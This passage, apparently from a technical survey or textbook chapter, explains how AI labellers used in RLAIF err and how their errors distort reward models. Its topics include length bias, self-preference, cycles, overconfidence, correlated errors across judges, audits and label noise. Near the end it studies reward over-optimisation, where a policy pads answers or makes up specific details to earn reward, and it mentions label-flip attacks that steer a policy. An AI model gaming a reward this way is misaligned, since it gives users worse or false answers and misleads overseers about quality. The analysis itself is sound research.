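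Labellers also differ from each other. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three judges but not in a fourth, Skywork, and warns that overall agreement with people can hide such differences. Measuring accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response is better and pairs where the shorter one is better can reveal them. If the two groups are equally large, a labeller that scores 78% on both has the same overall accuracy as one that scores 96% when the longer response is better and 60% when the shorter one is. Training on the second labeller's preferences will teach a policy to pad its answers.

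Whether models favour their own writing is more disputed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 versions, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Every model placed its own answers higher than the average rank from the other seven judges, and the overall gap was 1.22 positions. Showing the names reduced the gap by only about 0.09.

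Because the comparison holds the answer fixed, writing good answers does not by itself make a model look biased towards them. However, the comparison does not show why the model that wrote the answer rates it higher. A model that wrongly treats a drug as safe will describe it as safe in its answer and then mark that answer as accurate, which looks like self-preference but comes from repeating the same mistake.

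*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference without having the models write anything. Ten models each selected 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared once the team adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. But judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when told, truthfully or not, that it was their own than when told it was another model's.

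The two results are compatible if the preference comes from the prose or from shared beliefs, because Chae and colleagues removed the prose and left little room for shared beliefs to have an effect. They also cite an estimate that nearly 90% of measured self-preference is due to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a test that accounts for this uncertainty. On questions the judge got wrong, the test compares how often the judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. It counts only the excess votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

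In RLAIF, both responses in a pair usually come from the same policy, so the labeller can't favour one because of who wrote it. It may still prefer a style like its own, and over many thousands of pairs that preference would push the policy towards writing like the labeller.

### Cycles

A labeller produces a cycle when it prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. If the items have a correct order, at least one of these labels is wrong. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a cycle, because the three score gaps r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. If the three labels have equal confidence, the reward model fits them best by giving all three items the same score.

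Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, so a labeller that answers at random produces cycles in 25% of triples. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, describe a way to count them without examining every triple. If the labeller has compared all pairs of n items, and item i won sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of cycles is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

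For example, suppose five responses win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. There are 10 triples, and the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8, so two of the triples are cycles (T = 2). Five responses can have at most five cycles (T_max = 5), so the coefficient of consistency, 1 − T/T_max, is 0.6. A perfectly consistent labeller scores 1.

Measured rates vary a great deal:

| Labeller | Material | Triples with a cycle |
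|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 20.9–22.9% |
| Four models of 2024–25 | Summaries, judged for coherence | 0.8–4.1% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |
| JEV | Political texts | 0.8% |

The first two rows come from Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to random. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three answers came from models of similar quality, and position bias explained only part of them. The results for summaries come from Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, those for long answers from *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), and the last row from *JEV versus LLMs*. The materials differ too much for the table to rank the models.

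Gupta and Kumar stress that low average rates hide problems, since 33–67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and criterion. But even rare cycles would affect many documents, because each had eight summaries and therefore 56 triples. A rate of 0.8%, spread evenly and independently, would put a cycle in about 36% of documents. Their finding that cycles cluster in some documents is more useful. For one judge, the typical document had one cycle in 56 triples, while the worst had 17, more than random answers would give on average. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of cycles across documents.

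Researchers disagree about what cycles mean. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest labels needed to remove all cycles and found that the resulting rankings agreed no better with people. They concluded that the cycles were scattered noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested that idea on material that included moral dilemmas. For every model and dataset, it found more violations than noise around a single ranking could explain. If a labeller ranks some pairs by one criterion and others by another, more labels will not remove the cycles, and no single reward score can fit them.

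A low cycle rate is also weak evidence that a judge is accurate. In Wang and colleagues' tests, asking judges for reasons made their pairwise rankings more accurate but also produced more cycles. Pokharel and colleagues warn that counting cycles cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. For example, the labeller that ranks grid states by straight-line distance never produces a cycle, because distances always form an order.

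### Overconfidence

A labeller is overconfident when the probabilities it gives its answers are higher than the share of those answers that are right. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes this as a pervasive problem. Overconfidence matters for RLAIF because soft labels limit the harm from a wrong answer only if the labeller gave that answer a lower probability.

A model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether its judgement is right. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared the relevance of search results. Gemma, an open Google model, had an average confidence of 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. In about 75% of the pairs where swapping the order reversed the models' verdict, their confidence was above 0.95 both times. JEV, however, reversed its verdict only when its confidence was low, so a tester has to measure how well confidence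 predicts errors for each labeller.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) grouped 490 pairs by the token probability the judge gave to answer A, then checked how often A was better in each group. In the lowest group, the probabilities averaged 0.03, but A was better in 31% of pairs. A reward model trained on a soft label of 0.03 is pushed towards a score gap of about 3.5 in favour of B, while a label of 0.31 would produce a gap of only 0.8. Asking the judge to state a probability in words reduced the average error over the groups from 0.27 to 0.12.

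Averaging the probabilities from both orders also helps. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) found in *SCOPE* that uncertainty calculated from this average predicted errors better than the usual confidence measures. In the search example, each item gets 0.97 when it comes first and 0.03 when it comes second, so its average is 0.5, which shows the uncertainty that either order alone would hide.

Language models share some mistakes, so checking one model's verdict with another is a weaker test than it seems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that one judging model had confidently got wrong. The three models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

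### What accuracy is measured against

For most language tasks, the reference answer is somebody's opinion. In the summary data that Lee and colleagues used, two people agreed on 73–77% of pairs. The highest accuracy a labeller could reach depends on how the disagreement is distributed, so it is not necessarily about 75%.

If two people agree on 75% of pairs, the best rate at which a labeller can expect to match one person's labels is between 75% and about 85%, depending on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. Suppose all pairs are equally difficult, and each person independently gives the majority view with probability q. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.75 when q is about 0.85, so a labeller that always gave the majority view would match any one person about 85% of the time. If instead everybody agrees on half of the pairs and opinion is evenly split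 on the rest, two people still agree 75% of the time, but no labeller can expect to match one person on more than 75% of the pairs.

On MT-Bench, people agree with each other only 64.6% of the time, but the classifier trained on activations reached 75.6% accuracy. Mukherjee and Sitaram write that agreement between people estimates the noise in the labels and does not limit how accurately a model can predict one fixed set of labels.

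A labeller that scores 78% has not necessarily misjudged the other 22% of pairs. In some of them it sided with most people against the one person whose label was recorded, and in others neither answer was better. The difference between two labellers' scores on the same pairs is easier to interpret than either score alone.

The reference labels used to test a judge can also be wrong, or can measure something different from what the judge is assessing. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 cases where a judge had apparently raised a false alarm, and found that none was a clear false alarm. In 22 of them, the judge had found a real error that the labels did not cover, because the labels only recorded whether the answer repeated one particular planted claim.

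### An audit

An audit of a labeller begins with a random sample of the pairs that it will actually label. A public benchmark is a poor substitute, as the two parts of LLMBar show. The sample size depends on the precision needed. If the expected accuracy is p and the acceptable margin is d, then at 95% confidence

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an accuracy of 78% and a margin of 3 points, this is 3.84 × 0.78 × 0.22 / 0.0009, or about 730 pairs. Halving the margin would take four times as many. If there is no estimate of the accuracy, the safe choice is p = 0.5, which gives about 1,070 pairs for a 3-point margin.

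The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, so each should come from a different prompt where possible. In the test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on required elements, the errors clustered by question. Treating all 1,800 verdicts as independent would have given a 95% interval of about 3.7–5.7% for the error rate. Accounting for the clusters more than doubled the interval's width, to 2.6–6.9%. Narrowing it to the original width would take nearly five times as much data.

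Next, people label the sample without seeing the AI's answer, or a program labels it where the true order is known. At least two people should judge each pair, to show how much they disagree. They should also be able to call a tie. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) point out in *DAPPER* that people struggle to choose between two robot movements that are equally good or equally bad.

The labeller then judges every pair in both orders. The auditor records how often the winner changes, which position the labeller favours when it does, and how accurate the averaged label is. To check for overconfidence with the same data, the auditor sorts the averaged probabilities into about five groups and compares the probabilities in each group with its share of right answers.

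Measuring cycles requires a separate sample, because pairs drawn at random rarely form complete triples. If the auditor labels each possible pair with 10% probability, only about one triple in a thousand will have all three comparisons. Drawing whole triples, such as three responses to the same prompt, works better. Estimating a cycle rate of about 4% to within 2 points takes about 370 triples, or about 2,200 calls to the labeller if each pair is shown in both orders. It requires no human labels.

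The last step is to split accuracy by whether the longer response is better or worse, whether the pair is close or clear, and whether a false statement is present. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also measures the judge's agreement with people separately for pairs where people prefer one model's answer and pairs where they prefer its opponent's. The same split can show whether a labeller favours the newer policy over the older one. However, the margin of error grows quickly as the groups get smaller. Four equal groups from a sample of 730 have a margin of 6 points each, and a type that makes up a tenth of the sample has a margin of 9.5. For rare but important types, the auditor can collect extra pairs, then weight each type by its true share when calculating overall accuracy.

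In the locked-door grid, only this last step would reveal the straight-line labeller's error. Moving closer to the goal is often progress, so the labeller's overall accuracy might look respectable until the auditor separates the states where the agent still needs the key from those where it is already through the door.

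## What repeated questions reveal about a label

Splitting accuracy by type of state requires an answer key. Asking the labeller about the same pair several times only requires more queries. The idea is that a model will repeat an answer it is certain of and vary one it is guessing. Lin and colleagues define the confidence of a label as the share of queries that favour one item:

conf(a preferred to b) = (answers that prefer a) / (all answers for the pair)

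If 7 out of 10 answers prefer response a, the confidence is 0.7, and training on the ten answers has the same effect as training on one soft label of 0.7. An even split gives a score gap of 0, and Lin and colleagues built their reward for agents on this property. Unanimous answers cause a problem because a label of 1 makes training keep widening the score gap without limit. A common fix is to add one imaginary answer to each side, which changes the label for five out of five from 1 to 6/7 and gives a gap of 1.8.

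Repeated queries can return different answers only if something varies between them, usually the random choice of tokens, and the temperature setting controls how random that choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so ten queries return essentially the same answer. At temperature 1, if the answer is a single token, the share of queries that return it only estimates the probability the model assigns to that token. One query is enough to read that probability directly, without the standard error of about 0.15 in a share from ten queries.

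Repetition is therefore more useful when token probabilities are unavailable or uninformative. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that Claude models have never returned them and that Gemini stopped returning them at version 3.1 Pro. Probabilities are uninformative once the model has argued for one answer. Repeating the whole process, including the explanation, recovers some of the lost uncertainty because different explanations can lead to different answers.

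### Independent and persistent errors

Suppose each answer is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent. A majority of five is right if at least three answers are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

If nine voters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 73% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in his jury theorem, published in 1785, that a large enough majority is almost certainly right if voters are better than chance and err independently.

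The straight-line labeller breaks the second condition. On the example pair, nine queries return nine wrong answers and a confidence of 1.

Real labellers fall in between. The table compares three hypothetical labellers, each of which is right 60% of the time when asked once about each pair. The mixed labeller is always right on 30% of pairs, always wrong on 20%, and right 60% of the time on the remaining 50%.

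| Answers per pair | Independent errors | Mixed | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 64% | 60% |
| 9 | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 72% | 60% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% | 60% |

Voting moves each pair's label towards the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, voting makes the label less likely to be correct. For example, on a pair where the model is right 40% of the time, a majority vote over five answers is right only 32% of the time.

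A tester can tell the three labellers apart by asking each one about every pair twice. The labeller with independent errors gives different answers on 48% of pairs, the mixed one on 24%, and the one with persistent errors on none.

### How common persistent errors are

Persistent errors make up a larger share of mistakes in larger models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models answer trivia and science questions at temperature 0, then sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

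The same paper also tested how well the spread of repeated answers separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The spread scored 0.82–0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent ones.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same problem on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer in at least 80% of 50 samples for 77% of the results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of consistency less often, and 36% of its consistent answers were wrong. In a smaller check on Claude models, Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate.

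Some of this consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before for only 56% of 48 questions. Repeating an identical prompt does not reveal this kind of error, which is another reason to swap the items in half of the queries.

These experiments used questions with known answers. Preference labels may behave differently, but the best-known test of repetition on them was also discouraging.

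### Sixteen explanations instead of one

Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations for each pair of summaries and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" after each one. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% with a single explanation written at temperature 0 to 76.2% with 16 at temperature 0.3, 75.1% at 0.5, 74.0% at 0.7 and 72.8% at 1.0. They had expected averaging to improve the labels.

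They suggest that random sampling produces worse explanations. For example, the labeller was sampling at temperature 1.0 when it credited the wrong kitten summary with mentioning Giardia. However, they found no common pattern when they read the explanations, and bad explanations can't fully account for the result. If bad explanations led to random errors, averaging over 16 explanations should have removed more errors than averaging over 4, but the two results differed by at most 0.4 points. With independent errors, a labeller that is right 60% of the time would gain about 12 points by going from 5 answers to 17.

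The higher temperature may have changed which answer the model gave most often on close pairs, which averaging cannot undo. The experiment also changed the temperature and the number of explanations together. Lee and colleagues do not report results for a single explanation at the higher temperatures, so averaging may have helped a little without making up for the damage from sampling. For PaLM 2 in 2023, 16 explanations sampled at a higher temperature did worse than one at a lower temperature, but this does not show that averaging itself is harmful.

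### Which measure of confidence to trust

Repeating a question could still improve a soft label by making its confidence better calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues did not test this, because their measure of agreement only counts which item the label favours.

A tester can measure a model's confidence by repeating the question, reading the token probabilities, or asking the model how confident it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that these measures are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another.

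Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared stated confidence with the share of ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. They also trained a probe, a small linear model that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. These are the average gaps between confidence and accuracy on pairs labelled by people, where lower is better:

| Judge | Stated confidence | Share of ten answers | Probe |
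|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Repeating the question was the worst of the three methods for Llama and the best for Qwen. On another benchmark, it made the Llama judge overconfident and the Qwen judge underconfident, so no single correction would work for both.

The probe did well for both models with about a tenth of the computation, but it needs access to the model's activations and a set of verdicts known to be right or wrong. Its confidence was also too low on the easier RewardBench pairs, where it had a gap of 0.11, compared with 0.03 for Qwen's stated confidence.

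For newer models, asking for a confidence figure may be enough. Hsiao had judges argue that an answer met a criterion, argue that it did not, and then give a verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt warned them that they had been overconfident before. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the calibration error fell from 8.9% with a plain request for confidence to 3.8% with this prompt.

Among GPT models, stated confidence agreed more closely with expert ratings at each step from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while the agreement of scores based on token probabilities rose and fell. Older models became less accurate when given the longer prompt. Hsiao's judges assessed one answer at a time, so the result may not apply to pairs of answers.

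### Errors that different models share

A second model could catch errors that the first one always repeats, if it doesn't make them too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, while random picks would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even those from different companies.

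A preference label has only one wrong option, so two models that are both wrong always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with the correlation φ between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges fail on exactly the same items. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

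n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, φ was 0.44, so the panel was worth 9/4.52, or about two votes. Its majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and a predicted 99.5% for independent judges of the same quality. Adding more judges of this kind could never raise the total above 1/0.44, or about 2.3 votes.

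Kohli also tested whether the judges could tell if one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the standard. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges for reasons first raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so using judges from different companies does not guarantee different errors.

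Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But their test was stricter, because both models had to give the same wrong answer to an open question every time. Llama was also much larger and could presumably answer many questions that Qwen couldn't. When they used a second model to help detect a small Qwen model's self-consistent errors, the second model's size mattered more than its family. The detection score rose from 0.83 to 0.85 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.87 with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.88 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

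### What a panel can still add

Kohli's best judge did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset, but identifying it required an answer key. Without an answer key, a panel protects against choosing a bad judge. But training one judge on human labels can be a better use of money. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, one 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences was more accurate than the majority vote of eight untrained judges.

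*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues for keeping even weak judges when some pairs with known answers are available. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the tester can reverse its votes. If the judges' errors are independent, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below 50%.

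Li used half of the pairs in each benchmark to weight the judges and correct their combined probability, then tested the result on the other half. On RewardBench 2, all 174 judges together had an average loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. Selecting the best judges could still improve accuracy before the correction, so the full panel's advantage is in its probabilities.

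This matters for soft labels. But both losses are so small that the combined judges must have been almost always right, and the gain may not carry over to harder material. Weighting also did little for Kohli's panel, where the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

### Another model or another repeat

The correlation formula also applies to repeated answers from one model. If single answers have accuracy a, and two answers to the same pair contradict each other at rate c, then

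φ = 1 − c / (2a(1 − a))

The mixed labeller from the earlier table has a = 0.6 and c = 0.24, so φ is 0.5 and asking it the same question endlessly is worth two independent votes. The formula also works for two different models, provided they are about equally accurate.

Suppose a labeller has an accuracy of 78% and contradicts itself on 6% of pairs, while a second model with the same accuracy disagrees with it on 18%. The correlation between errors is about 0.83 for repeated answers from the labeller and 0.48 for answers from the two models. Two answers from the labeller are worth 1.10 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be worth 1.21. One answer from each model is worth 1.36.

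Asking a second model helps more than asking the first one again when the two are about equally accurate and their errors are less correlated with each other than the first model's errors are across repeats. A much weaker model may not help more, because most of its disagreements with the first model may be its own mistakes. For six of the nine judges in Kohli's panel, removing that judge alone made the majority vote more accurate.

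Two models can also make the same error because they are given the same prompt. If the prompt's description of the grid emphasises the distance to the goal, both may ignore the locked door. Changing the description may then help more than changing the model.

### What each query costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that a label cost $0.057 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, including an explanation and both orders. Sampling 16 explanations in each order takes 32 queries and would cost about $0.91, more than their $0.67 estimate for a human label. Most of the cost was for reading the 830-token prompt. If the provider charged for each prompt only once for all 16 explanations, the label would cost about $0.17. Current prices differ, but without such a discount the cost still grows in proportion to the number of queries.

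The money spent on repeated questions could instead pay for labels on new pairs. A reward model trained on many pairs already averages out some random errors, because it gives similar states similar scores. In the locked-door grid, Lin and colleagues trained a score model on single answers from Mixtral, an open model. Mixtral ranked 65% of pairs correctly, and the score model ranked 74% correctly. With Llama-3 8B, accuracy rose only from 54% to 55%.

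A sensible minimum is one query in each order, which also reveals position bias. The audit sample then shows whether more queries are worthwhile. For the labeller with a correlation of 0.83, two answers are worth 1.10 votes and five are worth only 1.16. For the mixed labeller, two answers are worth 1.33 votes, five are worth 1.67, and nine are worth only 1.80.

The number of queries need not be the same for every pair. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers agree, and it used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. For preference labels, this means extra queries are needed only for pairs that get contradictory labels in the two presentation orders, unless the designer prefers to discard those pairs. Pairs with a persistent error will pass after two queries, but more queries would not have corrected them.

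## How wrong labels change the reward and the trained policy

Wrong labels scattered at random mostly weaken the reward. If they favour the same feature, such as length, the reward model learns to score responses with more of that feature higher, and the policy learns to produce more of it.

### Random flips

Suppose an error-free labeller would prefer response a to response b with probability p, and chance then reverses each label with probability e. A label can favour a because the labeller preferred a and the label survived, or because the labeller preferred b and chance reversed it:

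P(label favours a) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.25, the labels favour a only 70% of the time. The reward model fits its scores to that rate, so the gap between the scores of a and b shrinks from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

The lead over an even split is now (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5). If e is below one half, this has the same sign as p − 0.5, so with enough labels the reward model still puts the two responses in the right order. But a smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance. The last column gives the number of labels needed to establish the order of this pair with the same confidence, relative to the number needed without flips.

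| Flip rate e | Labels that favour a | Learned score gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 | 1× |
| 0.10 | 82% | 1.52 | 2.6× |
| 0.25 | 70% | 0.85 | 9× |
| 0.40 | 58% | 0.32 | 68× |
| 0.45 | 54% | 0.16 | 276× |

For pairs that are nearly even to begin with, the factor is about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 4 at a flip rate of 0.25.

Flipped labels also shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. However obvious a preference is, labels can't favour the better response more than 1 − e of the time, so at e = 0.25 no gap can exceed log 3, or about 1.1. The gap for a pair with p = 0.99 falls from 4.6 to 1.1, while the gap for a pair with p = 0.6 falls from 0.41 to 0.20. The reward model therefore loses most of the difference between a slightly better response and a much better one.

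The policy then moves less. When training maximises the score minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible policy has a simple form, which Liu, Shi and Sun give in their survey:

new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β)

With β = 0.5, a reward gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds of a over b by 81 relative to the starting model, and a gap of 0.85 multiplies them by 5.4. Random flips shrink the gap, so they act much like a larger β.

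Some of the faults that an audit finds behave this way, including random self-contradiction and, if the order of the items is random, position bias. The large PaLM 2 picked the first item regardless of content on roughly 18% of pairs. With random ordering, it would be right on half of those pairs by chance, so the bias is equivalent to a flip rate of about 9%. But if the program that builds the prompts always puts the newer policy's response first, the same bias becomes a consistent preference for the newer policy.

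### What happens in training with noisy labels

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the standard noise test, which reverses the labels on a fixed share of the training pairs, chosen uniformly at random. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran a broader version on summaries and helpful dialogue. They used a large reward model to label pairs of responses from a small language model, treated those labels as correct, and then corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. They trained the small model on the result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A response's score is β times the log of the factor by which training changes its probability.

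Below 30% noise, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the time at 45% noise, and dropped below half only when the labels were completely random. The last column of the table above may explain why the win rate falls faster at high noise. As e rises, the lead over chance shrinks steadily, but the number of labels needed grows slowly at first and then very quickly, so a dataset of fixed size is large enough until e gets high.

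Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise: uniform flips, flips concentrated on close pairs, and random errors added to each response's score. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm, and they concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. That conclusion is too broad for AI labels, because all three kinds of noise produce errors that are independent from one response or pair to the next. None of them resembles a labeller that always prefers the longer answer.

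For reward models, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on human preferences with seven levels, from much worse to much better, and replaced some of the labels with a random level. These are the average scores on two benchmarks for reward models:

| Labels replaced | Pairs reversed (approx.) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
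| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The second column is needed because a random level reverses a preference only three times in seven, so "25% noise" in this experiment is much milder than a flip rate of 0.25. Even the drop from 0.843 to 0.804 may be partly luck. In a separate test, the team moved labels up or down by one level, which can create or remove a tie but never reverses a preference. The RewardBench averages for those models still ranged from 0.808 to 0.846, with no steady trend as the share of moved labels grew.

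The team reports that the reward model is robust to these one-level moves, which it calls "systematic" noise. But half of the moves go up and half go down, regardless of content, so they largely cancel out.

### Errors that share a direction

Consider a labeller that judges quality correctly but also likes length. When it compares two responses, every extra 100 words is worth 0.5 on the score scale. The Bradley-Terry model has no difficulty with such a labeller, because a single set of scores explains its choices perfectly:

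learned reward = true quality + 0.5 × (length in hundreds of words)

Suppose that quality depends only on length and is highest at 200 words, with quality equal to 1 − 0.1 × (length in hundreds of words − 2)². Only differences in reward matter, so the table shifts the reward to equal the quality at 100 words.

| Length | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 200 words | 1.00 | 1.50 |
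| 300 words | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 450 words | 0.38 | 2.13 |

Given a 200-word response and a 300-word response, an unbiased labeller would prefer the shorter one 52% of the time, but the biased labeller prefers the longer one 60% of the time. A thousand of the biased labeller's labels on this pair would be enough to estimate the 60% to within about 3 points, and a million would be enough to estimate it almost exactly, but neither set could be used to estimate the 52%. More labels make the reward model match the labeller more closely, including its bias.

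The same reasoning applies to invented facts. In the example of the adopted kittens, the labeller counted an unsupported diagnosis in a summary's favour. A single error like this would be one wrong label among thousands. But if the labeller does this whenever a summary contains a specific detail that it doesn't check, the reward model learns to reward specific details, and the easiest way for a policy to produce more of them is to make them up.

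A small set of wrong labels can therefore do a lot of damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that reverse a small, carefully selected subset of labels to steer a policy towards a chosen target.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested label flips that follow a pattern but aren't caused by an attacker. Their version of the flip formula gives each pair its own e. They reversed labels by a fixed rule based on features of the pair, such as the lengths of the two responses. The rule reversed nearly all pairs of certain types and left the others unchanged. They used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model on the dialogue dataset HH_Golden. Trained on clean labels, the model ranked 98.9% of clean test pairs correctly. With 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the training labels reversed, it ranked 93.5%, 83.5%,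 73.3% and 58.6% correctly.

A model that applied the flipping rule perfectly to the test pairs would score about 89%, 79%, 70% and 60%. The measured figures are close to these, which suggests that the model learned much of the rule along with the preferences. If the flips had been random, there would have been no rule to learn. The average flip rate over the whole dataset never reaches one half, the point at which the correct order is lost, but the rate within the affected types of pair is close to 1.

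### Over-optimisation

In the length example, increasing the length from 100 to 200 words raises both the quality and the reward. Beyond 200 words, the reward keeps rising while the quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy also earns more reward on new prompts, but the reward no longer reflects what people wanted.

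The bias can be hard to detect before training starts. Suppose the starting model writes 100 words 60% of the time, 200 words 30%, 300 words 9% and 450 words 1%. Most pairs of different lengths then consist of a 100-word and a 200-word response, and the longer one is truly better. Among pairs that differ in quality, the biased reward model ranks 83% correctly, which an auditor might well accept. But if training produces a policy that writes mostly 300 or 450 words, the same reward model wrongly ranks almost every pair of that policy's responses that differ in quality. Optimisation moves the policy towards the responses on which the reward model errs most, because the reward model overrates them.

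A stale reward model can fail in the same way even if every label is correct. If all the training responses were between 100 and 200 words long, an unbiased labeller would usually prefer the longer one in each pair, and the reward model could learn that longer is always better because it had no 450-word examples to correct it. Lee and colleagues mention the usual solution, which is to retrain the reward model periodically on the latest policy's responses, though this takes time. Retraining would soon correct the mistake if the new labels came from an unbiased labeller, but the length-biased labeller would reinforce it, whether by labelling new pairs or by scoring responses directly.

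The size of a reward model's errors matters as well as their number, because training pushes a policy much harder toward a response overrated by 20 points than toward one overrated by half a point. On RewardBench, Afsharrad and colleagues found that a standard Bradley-Terry reward model misranked 433 pairs by an average of 3.8 points, and by as much as 20. Their own model, which also learned from the strength of each preference, misranked 282 pairs by an average of 0.5. The two models may use different scales, so the ratio of the averages may exaggerate the improvement.

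### What the KL penalty can do

The KL penalty lowers the reward for each sampled response by β times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability. If 450-word responses become 50 times as common, the penalty on each one is 3.9β. Moving from 100 to 450 words gains 1.2 points of reward, which is less than the penalty of 3.9 at β = 1 but well above the penalty of 0.39 at β = 0.1.

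Applying the formula for the best policy to the example gives:

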